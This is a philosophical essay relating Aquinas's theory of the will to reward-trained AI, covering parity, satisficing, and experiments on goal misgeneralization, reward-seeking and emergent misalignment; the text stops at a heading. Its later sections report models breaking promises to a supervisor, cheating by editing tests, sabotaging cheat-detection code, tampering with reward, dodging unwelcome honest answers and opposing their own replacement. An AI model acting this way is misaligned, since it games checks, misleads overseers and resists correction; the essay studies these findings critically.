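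A limit on risk can make an agent's preferences violate independence. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, give the example of an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a limit. Suppose the limit is an average risk of 10 percent. A nearby field offers 4 units of food at a 5 percent risk, and a distant one offers 10 units at 15 percent. The animal should choose the nearby field, because the distant one exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the animal goes out at all, and staying home carries no risk. The distant field then averages 5 units at 7.5 percent, which is within the limit, and the nearby one averages 2 units at 2.5 percent. The animal should now plan on the distant field, so its preference has reversed.

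It isn't obvious that a rational agent should have preferences like these. Once the coin sends the animal out, it faces the 15 percent risk it would have refused before. Engineers do use constraints on average risk, but an agent that limited the risk of each trip would not reverse its choice in this way.

Hamidi and Deacon argue that completeness fails too, because evolution produces organisms that no single scale can rank; grass, for example, is neither better nor worse than grasshoppers. But a grasshopper might still have a complete ranking of its own options, so this example does not show that any one animal's goals are incomplete.

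Using several numbers solves some of these problems. Miura proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that several Markov rewards can together single out any set of acceptable deterministic policies. Abel and Ho list eleven formal ways to state a goal, eight of which can express more than a Markov reward can. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes eliminating the reward function altogether, arguing that maximizing reward makes systems hard to interpret. An argument against machine wills based on the narrowness of a single reward would therefore apply to only some of the machines engineers could build.

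### What fixes the weight

Suppose that Ben can spend the evening swimming (option A) or eating at a restaurant (option B). Swimming scores 8 for health and 2 for enjoyment, and the restaurant scores 3 for health and 6 for enjoyment. If health has weight w and enjoyment has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

- A: 8w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 6w
- B: 3w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − 3w

The scores alone don't determine what Ben should do, because the totals also depend on w, the weight he gives health. Swimming has the higher total when 2 + 6w is greater than 6 − 3w, or when w is greater than 4/9. If he gives health and enjoyment equal weight, swimming is ahead by 5 to 4.5. If he gives health a weight of 0.4, the restaurant is ahead by 4.8 to 4.4.

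Engineers training an agent by reward may choose w themselves, or they may ask people to compare pairs of evenings and then calculate the weight that best predicts the answers. If the raters split evenly between swimming and the restaurant, that weight is 4/9. The weight can also vary, and might be higher after a week at a desk and lower on a birthday. Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge that the good can still be written as a single number when the weight shifts, because the description of the situation can include whatever changes the weight.

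In *Reward is not enough*, a reply to Silver et al., Glukhov (2022) argues that such trade-offs are probably resolved from outside the agent. He points out that the kitchen robot could maximize cleanliness by getting rid of the children and pets who make the mess. A person has to forbid this, and has to reconsider the robot's instructions whenever the family gets a new pet.

Glukhov's point is stronger about where the weights come from than about each decision. A language model can reason about whether health should matter more to Ben tonight and change its recommendation, although training shaped that reasoning. The weights in the reward may also differ from those the system learns. People's weights, too, come partly from outside, through upbringing and temperament, so an outside origin alone can't distinguish Ben from the machine.

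Interpretations of Aquinas differ on what fixes the weight w for his agent. On Bowlin's and Pasnau's readings, w has a definite value before Ben chooses, as it does in the machine. On Hoffmann and Michon's reading, w has no definite value until Ben chooses, and only afterward can an observer infer from his swim that it was above 4/9.

Watching Ben for longer would not show who was right. If he swims on Monday and goes to the restaurant on Tuesday, Hoffmann and Michon can say that he weighed the goods differently, while a determinist can say that something about Tuesday lowered w. Both accounts fit any list of choices. The utility theorem doesn't help decide between them, because it starts from preferences, whatever produced them.

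### Whether free choice needs incommensurable goods

Some philosophers influenced by Aquinas argue that nobody could choose freely if all goods shared one scale. Grisez, Boyle and Finnis (1987), in *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends*, look for basic goods by asking why someone is doing something, and continuing to ask until no further reason remains. They find seven kinds:

- life and health
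- knowledge and the experience of beauty
- skill in work and play
- harmony with other people
- harmony among one's own feelings
- harmony among one's judgments, choices and behavior
- harmony with God or some other source of meaning greater than human beings

They argue that these goods are incommensurable, meaning that none of them, considered simply as a good, is better than another. The goods could share a common scale only if they were all of one kind, in which case they would not be distinct categories, or if they derived their value from something more basic, in which case they would not be basic.

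Grisez and colleagues also find incommensurability within a single good. Someone may want a vacation for one set of reasons and still have to choose between the beach and the mountains, each of which has some appeal the other lacks.

Koons traces the argument from free choice to a 1976 book by Boyle, Grisez and Olaf Tollefsen. Applied to Ben, it runs roughly as follows:

1. If Ben chooses freely, he could take either option while seeing both exactly as he does now.
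2. He can choose an option only if choosing it makes sense in light of how he sees it.
3. If one option looked better to him overall, choosing the other would not make sense.
4. So if Ben chooses freely, neither option looks better to him overall.
5. Options that people choose between are rarely exactly equal, so they must usually be incommensurable.

Grisez and his co-authors argue almost the reverse of Aquinas's objector, who says people must take whatever looks best. They accept that a clearly better option would leave no free choice, but deny that people usually face one. They conclude that free choice is incompatible with a single natural end of human life, and recognize that this departs from Aristotle. In their view, people of good will can wish for a community in which everyone shares in all the basic goods, but only as an ideal, which nobody can pursue as a target or use to rank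 options.

The 1976 book claims Aquinas's support on the ground that he thought every option has only limited goodness. But limited goods can still be comparable. Saving a child's life lacks the fun of finishing a card game, but almost nobody would find it hard to choose between them. Koons uses a similar case to argue that people see immediately that some instances of one good outweigh some instances of another. He accepts that no single scale ranks every pair of options, but thinks Grisez and his co-authors exaggerate how many pairs can't be ranked.

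He also gives four reasons why free choice does not require goods of different kinds always to be incomparable:

- The argument covers only free choices, and some choices may not be free.
- One option may be better without the person knowing it, so ignorance can leave room for freedom.
- A ranking without degrees does not settle choices that involve risk. If Ben ranks a concert above a film and a film above staying home, his ranking does not tell him whether to give up a film for an even chance of the concert or of staying home. Every decision to stop deliberating carries some risk, because more thought might turn up something important.
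- A person may be free because he could have looked at the options differently, even if one of them looks better as he sees them now.

The reply about ignorance agrees with Aquinas's explanation of why God does not compel the will in this life. Koons is right that the last reply fits Aquinas's text, but it requires control over attention, so it faces the same regress that Gallagher and Dewan tried to stop. Hoffmann and Michon's army physician has a better chance of avoiding the regress, because she can consider both of her ends at once without being able to rank them. So some incommensurability helps a defender of free choice, even if Aquinas's argument does not require it.

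Thomists have a further reason to resist the stronger thesis. According to the Jacques Maritain Center's *Ethics Without God?*, they hold that God is the source of the hierarchy of goods and so unifies the human good. Koons builds on this by ranking life with God above scientific knowledge, and scientific knowledge above sensory perception. The ranking leaves many everyday choices open, such as whether Ben should swim. But the more completely God orders human goods, the less room there is for free choice based on incommensurability.

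*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely if the philosopher Isaiah Berlin was right that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. This follows if a complete representation has to include the fact that some values can't be ranked against each other, because a utility function ranks everything. But it doesn't follow that a program has to ignore that fact, because a program doesn't have to use a single utility function.

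### Options on a par

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par." Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an article in Oxford's student newspaper, gives the example of choosing between becoming a commercial lawyer and becoming a philosopher.

The two careers need not be equal. If they were, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice, but many people facing this choice would not find that it did. Chang argues separately that such options are still comparable. Mozart was clearly more creative than a terrible sculptor. Suppose the sculptor improves in tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. It seems unlikely that one tiny step could make him impossible to compare with Mozart. Critics reply that the comparison may become vague along the way,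 so there is no fact about exactly where "better" stops applying.

In the example of Ben's evening, swimming and the restaurant tie if w is exactly 4/9, but raising the restaurant's enjoyment from 6 to 6.1 gives it the higher score. A program with one fixed weight can therefore represent a tie but not parity, because a small improvement like this need not settle a choice between options on a par.

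The program could instead accept every w from 0.4 to 0.5 as reasonable, and rank an option as better only if it wins at all of those weights. Swimming wins at 0.5 and the restaurant wins at 0.4, so neither is better. If the restaurant's enjoyment rises to 6.1, swimming still wins when w is above about 0.45, so neither is better even after this small improvement. If the restaurant's enjoyment rose to 8, the restaurant would win throughout the range and the program would rank it as better. Chang might object that this represents disagreement among weights and not a fourth relation between values. Still, the program's rankings behave as parity should in this example, so a computer can represent the formal structure of a hard choice.

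Chang thinks that people facing options on a par can commit themselves to one and so give themselves a reason to pursue it. On her view, someone who commits to philosophy makes it the better career for her. Hoffmann and Michon find a similar power in Aquinas, though Aquinas would expect the person to see some good in philosophy first. Koons raises a difficulty for the similar claim that a choice sets a priority that stands until the person changes it. If she can change it whenever she likes, it is hard to see how the priority gives her a reason to continue.

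Chang concludes that a machine that faces a hard choice "should halt its processing and await human input" (quoted in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, 2025). In *Human in the Loop!* she nonetheless welcomes help from machines with decisions about careers, marriage, taxes and even war. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a publicly funded project in which she is developing a design based on parity.

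*AI Agents and Hard Choices* doubts that picking arbitrarily is always wrong in a hard choice, and notes that Chang assumes machines must recognize hard choices as people do. Stopping is also impractical for a machine that has to act quickly, and pointless when little is at stake. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) applies parity to conflicts between groups, which raises a political problem. If an AI system affects tenants and landlords differently, asking "a human" for input does not settle which human should answer.

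Chang's proposal leaves the commitment to people, so it suits someone who thinks machines have no will, but it doesn't show that they have none. A program could pick philosophy at random and then give it more weight, which would look like commitment from outside. Whether the program had committed itself would depend on whether it could regard philosophy as worth pursuing, and we can't tell that from the weights.

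### Whether God must make the best

Aquinas thought that God's will is perfectly directed to the good without maximizing anything. In the first part of the *Summa* (question 19, article 3), he argues that God necessarily wills his own goodness, as people necessarily will happiness. God wills other things for the sake of that goodness, but he does not have to, because it is complete without them and they add nothing to it. Aquinas compares them to a horse for a journey that the traveler could make on foot.

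Later Aquinas asks whether God could do better than he does (question 25, article 6). A thing cannot have a better essence and remain what it is, just as adding one to four gives a different number. But for anything God has made, he could make something else that is better. Aquinas says the present universe could not be better arranged given what it contains, since improving one part alone would spoil the whole, like overtightening one string of a harp. God could still make a better universe by adding other things.

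If a better universe is always possible, no one could follow an instruction to make the best one, just as no one could name the largest whole number. So God can't be a maximizer, and on Aquinas's account this is not a defect in his will.

The philosopher William Rowe objected in *Can God Be Free?* (2004) that Aquinas's God could not be perfectly good. Rowe relied on the principle that if an all-knowing being creates one world when it could have created a better one, there could be a being better than it. This produces a dilemma:

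- If there is a best possible world, a perfectly good God has to create it, and has no free choice about which world to create.
- If there is no best possible world, any creator could have done better, so no creator is perfectly good.

Aquinas falls under the second part. The text contains the beginning of a reply, because he distinguishes making a better thing from making a thing in a better way. God could make better things, but could not act more wisely or with more goodness. On this view, the quality of a world does not measure the goodness of its maker. Robert Adams had argued in 1972 that a creator who makes a less than perfect world need not wrong anyone, since people who never exist have no complaint. He also argued that God's grace includes loving creatures who have not earned it. Rowe answered that a being can do nothing wrong and still be less good than one that does more.

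Rowe's answer is persuasive when there is a best option. A doctor who could cure a patient completely with no drawback, but chooses to cure him halfway, is not a perfectly good doctor. His answer is less persuasive when there is always a better option, because then Rowe faults the creator for not doing something that no creator could do. Rowe accepts this and concludes that a perfectly good creator is impossible in such a case. Someone who thinks that goodness consists in how one responds to value, and not only in how much of it one produces, has no reason to accept his principle.

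If Aquinas's position is at least coherent, being directed to the good need not mean producing as much of it as possible. This applies only partly to people. God can do without creatures because he already has the perfect good, but Ben does not have it and is still looking for happiness. Like God, though, he can reach his end without most particular goods, including tonight's swim.

Engineers can also build systems that don't maximize. The economist Herbert Simon called accepting a good enough option "satisficing", and a program can do this by stopping its search once an option reaches a set score. But someone has to choose that score, and the program stops whether or not it has found anything worth having. For Aquinas, God has no threshold to reach and creates because goodness tends to share itself.

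## Experiments on what reward-trained systems come to pursue

To learn what a system trained on a reward will pursue, we have to look at how the reward changes the system and then test the trained system, because we can't deduce what it will pursue from theorems about what a reward can express.

### How one reward changes a policy

Suppose a policy can take action A or action B. It stores a score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The policy randomly selects A and receives a reward of 1.

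A common training rule, called policy gradient, now changes each score by the step size times the reward times a third number. For the action taken, that number is 1 minus its probability, and for the other action it is 0 minus its probability. With a step size of 0.1, the changes are:

- A: 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.05
- B: 0.1 × 1 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.05

A's probability rises to about 0.525, and a second reward for A would raise it to about 0.549. If the program had picked B and received the same reward, B's probability would have risen just as much.

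The reward was only a multiplier in the update. The policy still contains just two scores, and neither represents the reward. A large network's billions of weights could come to represent it, but the training rule works whether or not they do.

Engineers who train language models usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They look for the policy with the highest expected reward minus β times its distance from the starting model, where β sets how much the distance matters. (The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) If p0 is an action's starting probability and r its reward, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

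p0 · exp(r/β)

With equal starting probabilities, rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B, and β = 1, the best policy takes A with probability 0.73 and B with probability 0.27, for a net score of 0.62. Always taking A would earn a reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.69, for a net score of 0.31. Keeping the starting probabilities would score 0.5.

The best policy can therefore keep taking the action with the lower reward. The best policy also depends on the starting model. If the starting model had chosen A only 1 percent of the time, the best policy would choose it about 2.7 percent of the time. A trained language model's behavior comes partly from the text it was trained on before it received any rewards.

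Aquinas's objector said that a chooser must take the highest-ranked option. This policy sometimes takes a lower-ranked one, but only because it uses a random number to select its action, as a chatbot does to select its next word. It is therefore no freer than a policy that always takes the highest-ranked action.

### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

Turner's 2022 essay drew attention to this difference between what reward does to a system and what the system seeks. According to a forum post titled *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Whether it is depends largely on the algorithm. A program that predicts how much reward each plan would earn and carries out the plan with the highest prediction represents reward and selects actions by it, while the policy with two scores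 does neither.

An experiment from the same year showed that a system can learn to pursue something other than its reward or its designers' purpose. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles skillfully but tended to run to the right end anyway. It had learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

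Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) compares it to a program for diagnosing pneumonia that learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray. In both cases, an unintended solution scored as well in training as the intended one.

The CoinRun agent ran past the coin that would have earned it reward, so training by reward clearly does not always produce a system that aims at reward. It is less clear whether the agent had a goal at all or only a habit of moving right.

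In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be just as happy with another action that was guaranteed to bring the outcome about. Alice waters her plants, but she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it.

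If the CoinRun agent were guaranteed the coin wherever it went, it would presumably still run right, so it did not intend to get the coin. The test is useful because researchers can apply it to behavior without asking what the agent feels. But a thermostat passes a crude version of it, since it stops heating a room that the sun has already warmed. The test identifies the outcome an action depends on, whereas Aquinas also asks whether the agent understands that outcome as good.

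### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Language models have already been trained on text about rewards, so they could come to aim at reward more easily than the CoinRun agent could. But such an aim is hard to detect, because a model that tries to get a high score behaves identically to one that tries to do what its developers want whenever the program that scores its answers rewards what the developers want.

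Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separate the two by changing what a model believes about the grader:

1. They generate thousands of fictional memos, articles and other documents in which the grader rewards one coding style, such as double quotation marks, while another authority, such as the model's users, prefers the alternative.
2. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
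3. They give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often each uses the style.

The choice of quotation marks doesn't affect how the programs run, so little else would lead a model to switch. The researchers avoid stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognize a test and give the answer the testers seem to want. They include a second authority because a model that learns only the grader's preference may infer that everyone else shares it. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned of an invented European law on coding style. It reasoned that the leadership would want the law obeyed, so it followed the law.

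The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained, each to please a different authority: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most cases, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run that rewarded capability and included no safety training. Over the run, the grader's influence grew relative to that of users, leadership and the invented law, while the relative influence of those three changed little.

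In a more serious test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish its task. The table shows how often an early and a late version broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version of the model broke its promise about as often before it learned from any of the documents as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing. Most of the difference therefore came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty, which led the model to keep its word. The model behaved honestly in practice, but its honesty depended on what it believed would score well.

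Training that rewarded cheating strengthened the effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on programming tasks that they learned to pass by editing the tests. On one measure of coding style, the gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

This is good evidence that training by reward can make a model's behavior depend on its beliefs about reward, but it comes mostly from short programming tasks. The increase during ordinary training comes from a single run. The extra training on fictional documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody measured.

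The experiment does not show that reward was the models' ultimate aim. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification. Aquinas would distinguish these cases, because if a student wants good grades only to get into medical school, grades are not her end. The promise test also does not show that a model is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because breaking the promise both completes the task and pleases the grader.

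The results weaken the comparison with an arrow. An arrow carries no information about its target, whereas the late version of o3 adjusted its behavior based on information about the grader, sometimes after reasoning about it explicitly. If that counts as knowing an end and the means to it, the model meets part of Aquinas's condition for directing itself. But Aquinas holds that a will must be able to want anything good, and a score is only one particular good.

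### Preferences over hundreds of outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured preferences over a much wider range of goods. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented the outcomes in pairs to 23 language models and told each model to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders because models often favor whichever option comes first.

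The researchers then looked for a set of utilities that would predict the answers. They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x's average is 1 higher than y's and both spreads are 1, the model should pick x about 76 percent of the time.

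Larger models fit this pattern better. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in 25 percent of triples. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60 percent of the time.

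Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities resemble one another, and suspect that overlapping training text is the reason. If so, the rankings come largely from what people have written, and less from reward.

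A ranking that covers parrots, property rights and human lives has some of the breadth that Aquinas attributes to the will, though the format of the questions produces part of it. A model that can answer only "A" or "B" has to rank every pair, even if it has no preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also let 24 models answer that they had an equal preference or that it depends. When asked for their preferences directly, the models gave one of these two answers in 48 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. If some goods are incommensurable, forced-choice rankings call for caution, because the models cannot give that answer.

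Asking in both orders can also hide a bias, because a model that always answers "A" will pick each option half the time and look indifferent. Choices also vary with language. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) put 18 dilemmas to eight models in two languages and found that the probability of a given choice differed by about 0.20 on average between the languages.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that a utility function fitted to a fixed list of choices reveals much about a model's values. If a model really prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took statements from Mazeika's list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. In an invented example, the versions might range from a government that jails its critics to one that protects them. They compared every version with 30 unrelated statements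 and checked whether the model ever picked a better version less often than a worse one.

Across 16 model configurations, the order held completely in 59.5 percent of cases on average. The rate ranged from 10.1 percent for a model trained only to predict text to 80.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on. When the researchers asked models to compare two versions of the same statement directly, the models picked the better one about 97 percent of the time. They could tell which version was better, but often failed to apply that judgment when comparing a version with something else.

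Bigger models were not reliably more consistent. The smallest, middle and largest versions of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3, 54.1 and 41.3 percent without reasoning, and 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 percent with it. Reasoning raised scores at every size, as Aquinas might have expected of deliberation, but it helped less with statements about religion and personal freedom, on which people also disagree.

The measure counts a single small dip in any of the seven steps as a failure, even though the models' answers mostly moved in the right direction. But a model that gives the same answer at every step passes, despite ignoring the improvements. Opus 4.6 had the top score and also unusually flat results, so some of its apparent consistency may be insensitivity to the improvements.

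In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had twenty models choose between two tasks and then begin the one they chose. The models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task if it was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than if it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The size of this effect implies that, all else equal, a model would pass over such a question about 86 percent of the time.

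Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer preference cycles, which supports Mazeika's result. This is compatible with Ajayi's finding, because a model can rank a fixed set of options consistently and still not respond to an improvement in one of them as someone who valued the improvement would.

The preference for short, dull tasks is also hard to explain as a direct effect of reward, because developers often reward models for completing dull tasks. Wang and colleagues define a preference as a stable disposition to choose, and deliberately leave open whether the models enjoy anything. By this definition even a sheep has preferences, though Aquinas denied that sheep have a will.

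*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports a result closer to Aquinas's account of human choice. The models compared pairs of cities, radioactive atoms, jokes and moral dilemmas, and several rankings predicted their answers better than one did. The hungry man in Aquinas's example can also rank his two portions in more than one way. But Aquinas thinks the man can turn his attention from one ranking to another. A statistical fit cannot show whether a model has this control or whether the wording of the question determines which ranking it uses.

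### From one kind of wrongdoing to others

A being that wanted things because it saw them as good would need a general idea of good and bad, in which theft and lying, for example, both count as bad. The best evidence that models have something like this comes from experiments on how training one kind of behavior affects other kinds.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The training examples contained nothing about ethics, but afterward the models sometimes gave malicious advice and said that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the user in the training examples instead asked for flawed code to use in a security class. The code was the same, so the models must have responded to whether supplying it betrayed the user.

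A model trained to slip flaws into people's code can also start giving bad advice. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, relate this to the idea that a model learns from text to imitate many kinds of character, and that later training makes it act more like one of them. On this explanation, training the model to slip in flaws makes it more like a character who would do that, and such a character also gives bad advice.

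Betley's team trained the models on example answers, with no reward. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a similar effect from training by reward. Its researchers, led by Monte MacDiarmid, trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, all taken from Anthropic's own training. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, for instance by sabotaging code meant to detect cheating. Models often find such loopholes without instruction, as *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found in four games built with loopholes.

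The spread was much weaker when the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable, even though it still cheated and received the same rewards. Højmark and colleagues caution that models trained with such instructions can still generalize badly. But the comparison shows that reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns, since the same reward for the same act had different effects depending on whether the context made the act wrong.

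The two-action policy could not behave like this because it had no description of its actions. A language model has such descriptions, and they seem to include something like right and wrong. This brings it closer to the will as the *Summa* describes it, which differs from animal appetite because the intellect grasps things under general concepts. But the model may have learned only which behaviors tend to go together in text, with no concept of badness that explains why they do.

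*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* looked for a general evaluative signal inside language models. The researchers trained several models in a maze with no obvious emotional meaning and compared the internal activity associated with reward and punishment. The two patterns were nearly opposite. When they added the punishment pattern to a model's activity during unrelated tasks, the model described itself more negatively, refused more often and kept going back over its work. The rewards had made use of a pattern that existed before the maze training.

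The researchers interpret it as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals, and do not claim that the system feels anything. Such an estimate is very general because it applies to any goal. But it measures success at a goal the system already has, whereas Aquinas's good in general is what makes a goal worth adopting. A burglar who finds a window open is doing well relative to his goal, but that does not make burglary good.

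### Training a model to be virtuous

Del Pinal and colleagues also showed that good behavior can spread. They started with a small model, based on Mistral-7B, that had learned to be helpful but not to refuse anything, and gave unsafe answers to more than 90 percent of harmful requests. They then used a method called constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles guides the training:

1. The helpful model answers a harmful request, such as a question about the best time of day to rob a convenience store.
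2. A second model criticizes and rewrites the answer according to the principles.
3. The researchers train the first model to give the rewritten answer.

Researchers wrote four constitutions for training models. Three were based on the consequences of actions, on duties and on Aristotle's virtue ethics, and the fourth told the model to subordinate itself to humans. For each constitution, they trained some models on only one kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. All of these models also became safer in general. Even the worst one's rate of harmful answers was about 56 percentage points lower than the original model's.

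This could show that the models connected harassment with other wrongs, or that they learned to refuse suspicious requests, since the safety test mainly rewards refusal. To check, the researchers asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements about ethics. Models trained on the consequence-based constitution agreed more with utilitarian statements, and those trained on the duty-based one agreed more with statements about moral rules, even when the training had covered only one kind of request. So the models had learned more than refusal, though the rewritten answers may have revealed the reasoning behind them. The test provides little evidence about virtue, because the original model already agreed with statements favoring it.

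In a second paper, *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) compared virtuous models with subordinate and generic ones. When users asked for help with harmful acts, the virtuous models were as safe as the generic ones and safer than the subordinate ones, which were more willing to help. But the virtuous models also endorsed more statements about gaining power, improving themselves and avoiding human oversight. The researchers also tested the behavior of larger models in 240 scenarios, in which a model working for a fictional organization read in its inbox about a decision that affected it, such as a plan to replace it. The virtuous models opposed these decisions more often than the subordinate ones did.

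The title overstates the results. The score for opposing a decision counted polite requests to reconsider, which a conscientious employee might make, as well as blackmail. The virtuous constitution also called for autonomy and a sense of dignity, so the models resisted control partly because the researchers had trained them to. A constitution taken from Aquinas would differ, since he counts obedience and humility among the virtues.

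Neither paper used training by reward, so neither shows what reward-trained models come to pursue. Both show that a model can learn a fairly general disposition from a few hundred examples, and that more examples can strengthen it. Aquinas would call a lasting disposition like this a habit if a person had it. But he follows Averroes in describing a habit as something a person uses when he wills, so an honest man can still tell a lie. For the virtuous model to have a will in Aquinas's sense, something in it would have to decide whether to act on its training. These experiments measured only how strongly the training affected its behavior.

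## Seeking the reward signal instead of the good

A model that works for its grader's approval is pursuing a sign of good work, possibly without aiming to do good work. Aquinas considers a similar problem in humans when he asks whether happiness could consist in pleasure. He answers that pleasure comes from having something good, so it can't be the good people ultimately seek.

### Delight and the good attained

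An objector in the *Summa Theologiae* quotes Aristotle's remark that it is absurd to ask people why they want to be pleased. If the last end is whatever people want for no further reason, pleasure seems to qualify.

Aquinas begins his answer by saying that a person is delighted because he has, hopes for or remembers some good that suits him, even if it only appears good. Delight is the appetite's rest in that good. A mother who hears that her daughter has recovered from an illness is delighted at the recovery because she already wanted her daughter to be well. He compares delight to the ability to laugh, which every human has but which isn't what makes someone human. In the same way, delight accompanies happiness but isn't what happiness consists in.

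Aquinas concedes part of the objection. People want delight for itself, in the sense that they don't use it to get anything further, but they want it because of the good they delight in. He says a heavy body likewise falls and then lies still because of the same force.

Two questions later, he asks whether seeing God or delighting in the sight ranks higher in happiness. He argues that the will rests in something only because that thing is good. If the will sought the good merely to rest, its end would be its own act, which he has already ruled out. Delight is still necessary for happiness, as heat is necessary for fire.

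This is a good argument against the claim that people want nothing but pleasure, since the mother could not enjoy the news unless she wanted something besides enjoyment. It is weaker against the more modest claim that people sometimes want pleasure for its own sake. Once a man has learned that wine cheers him up, he can want the cheerfulness and stop caring about the wine. Aquinas would say that the man still wants the cheerfulness as a good but has overrated it. He also says that most people desire the pleasures of the senses because these are the easiest to notice. On his account, then, chasing the feeling is a common human mistake, and a machine that did something similar would resemble people in that respect.

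Aquinas's remarks about animals are closer to machine learning. An objector points out that nature attached pleasure to necessary activities so that animals would not neglect them. Aquinas agrees that God attached pleasure to eating so that animals would eat, but says that the animals themselves eat for the pleasure, because their senses present only particular pleasant things. A person's intellect grasps the universal good, so a person can want what God intended and enjoy it as a result.

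Like the maker in this story, engineers attach a reward to an activity because they want the activity, and they may get a system that pursues the reward instead. Animals can go wrong in the same way. A rat will drink water sweetened with saccharin, which tastes like food but doesn't nourish it.

### Taking over the signal

Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward of 1 for every minute in which its camera shows no litter. It could pick up the litter, or it could exploit a flaw in the measure by turning its camera to the wall. If it had access to its own computer, it could also bypass the measure by writing a 1 into the place where the computer stores the reward. Researchers call this reward tampering or wireheading.

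Whether the robot would tamper depends on how it chooses its actions. If it picks the plan it predicts will earn the most reward, it will write the 1 as soon as it learns that it can, because no amount of cleaning earns more. If training has only made it more likely to pick up litter, it would learn to tamper only if it happened to tamper during training and got rewarded for it.

Aquinas's discussion of fame fits tampering better than his discussion of pleasure does. He argues that people know of someone's merit because the merit exists, so a true reputation depends on a good that was already there. If the reputation is false, the famous person lacks that good. A score is similar, since an accurate score depends on the floor being clean, and falsifying the score leaves the floor dirty. Aquinas likewise says that virtuous people accept honor from others, who have nothing greater to give, but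 that working for the sake of honor would be ambition rather than virtue.

The parallel with delight is looser, because delight requires someone who is aware of a good. A language model has usually finished its answer before the training procedure computes the reward, and it doesn't have to feel or even detect the reward.

Aquinas holds that delight is part of the notion of a reward, because the will of someone who receives a deserved reward comes to rest. The number that training uses is therefore not a reward in his sense. Like delight, though, it strengthens the behavior it accompanies. Aquinas notes that people do what delights them with more care and perseverance, and training makes well-rewarded behavior more frequent. Delight has its effect through the person's enjoyment of the activity, while training changes the weights.

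A language model could still aim at a score it never perceives, because its training text describes graders and scores. The experiments on o3 suggest that a model's beliefs about a grader can affect its behavior. The closest human case is probably a man who seeks fame after his death. He will never experience it, but he knows what it is and can work toward it.

### Cheating in released models

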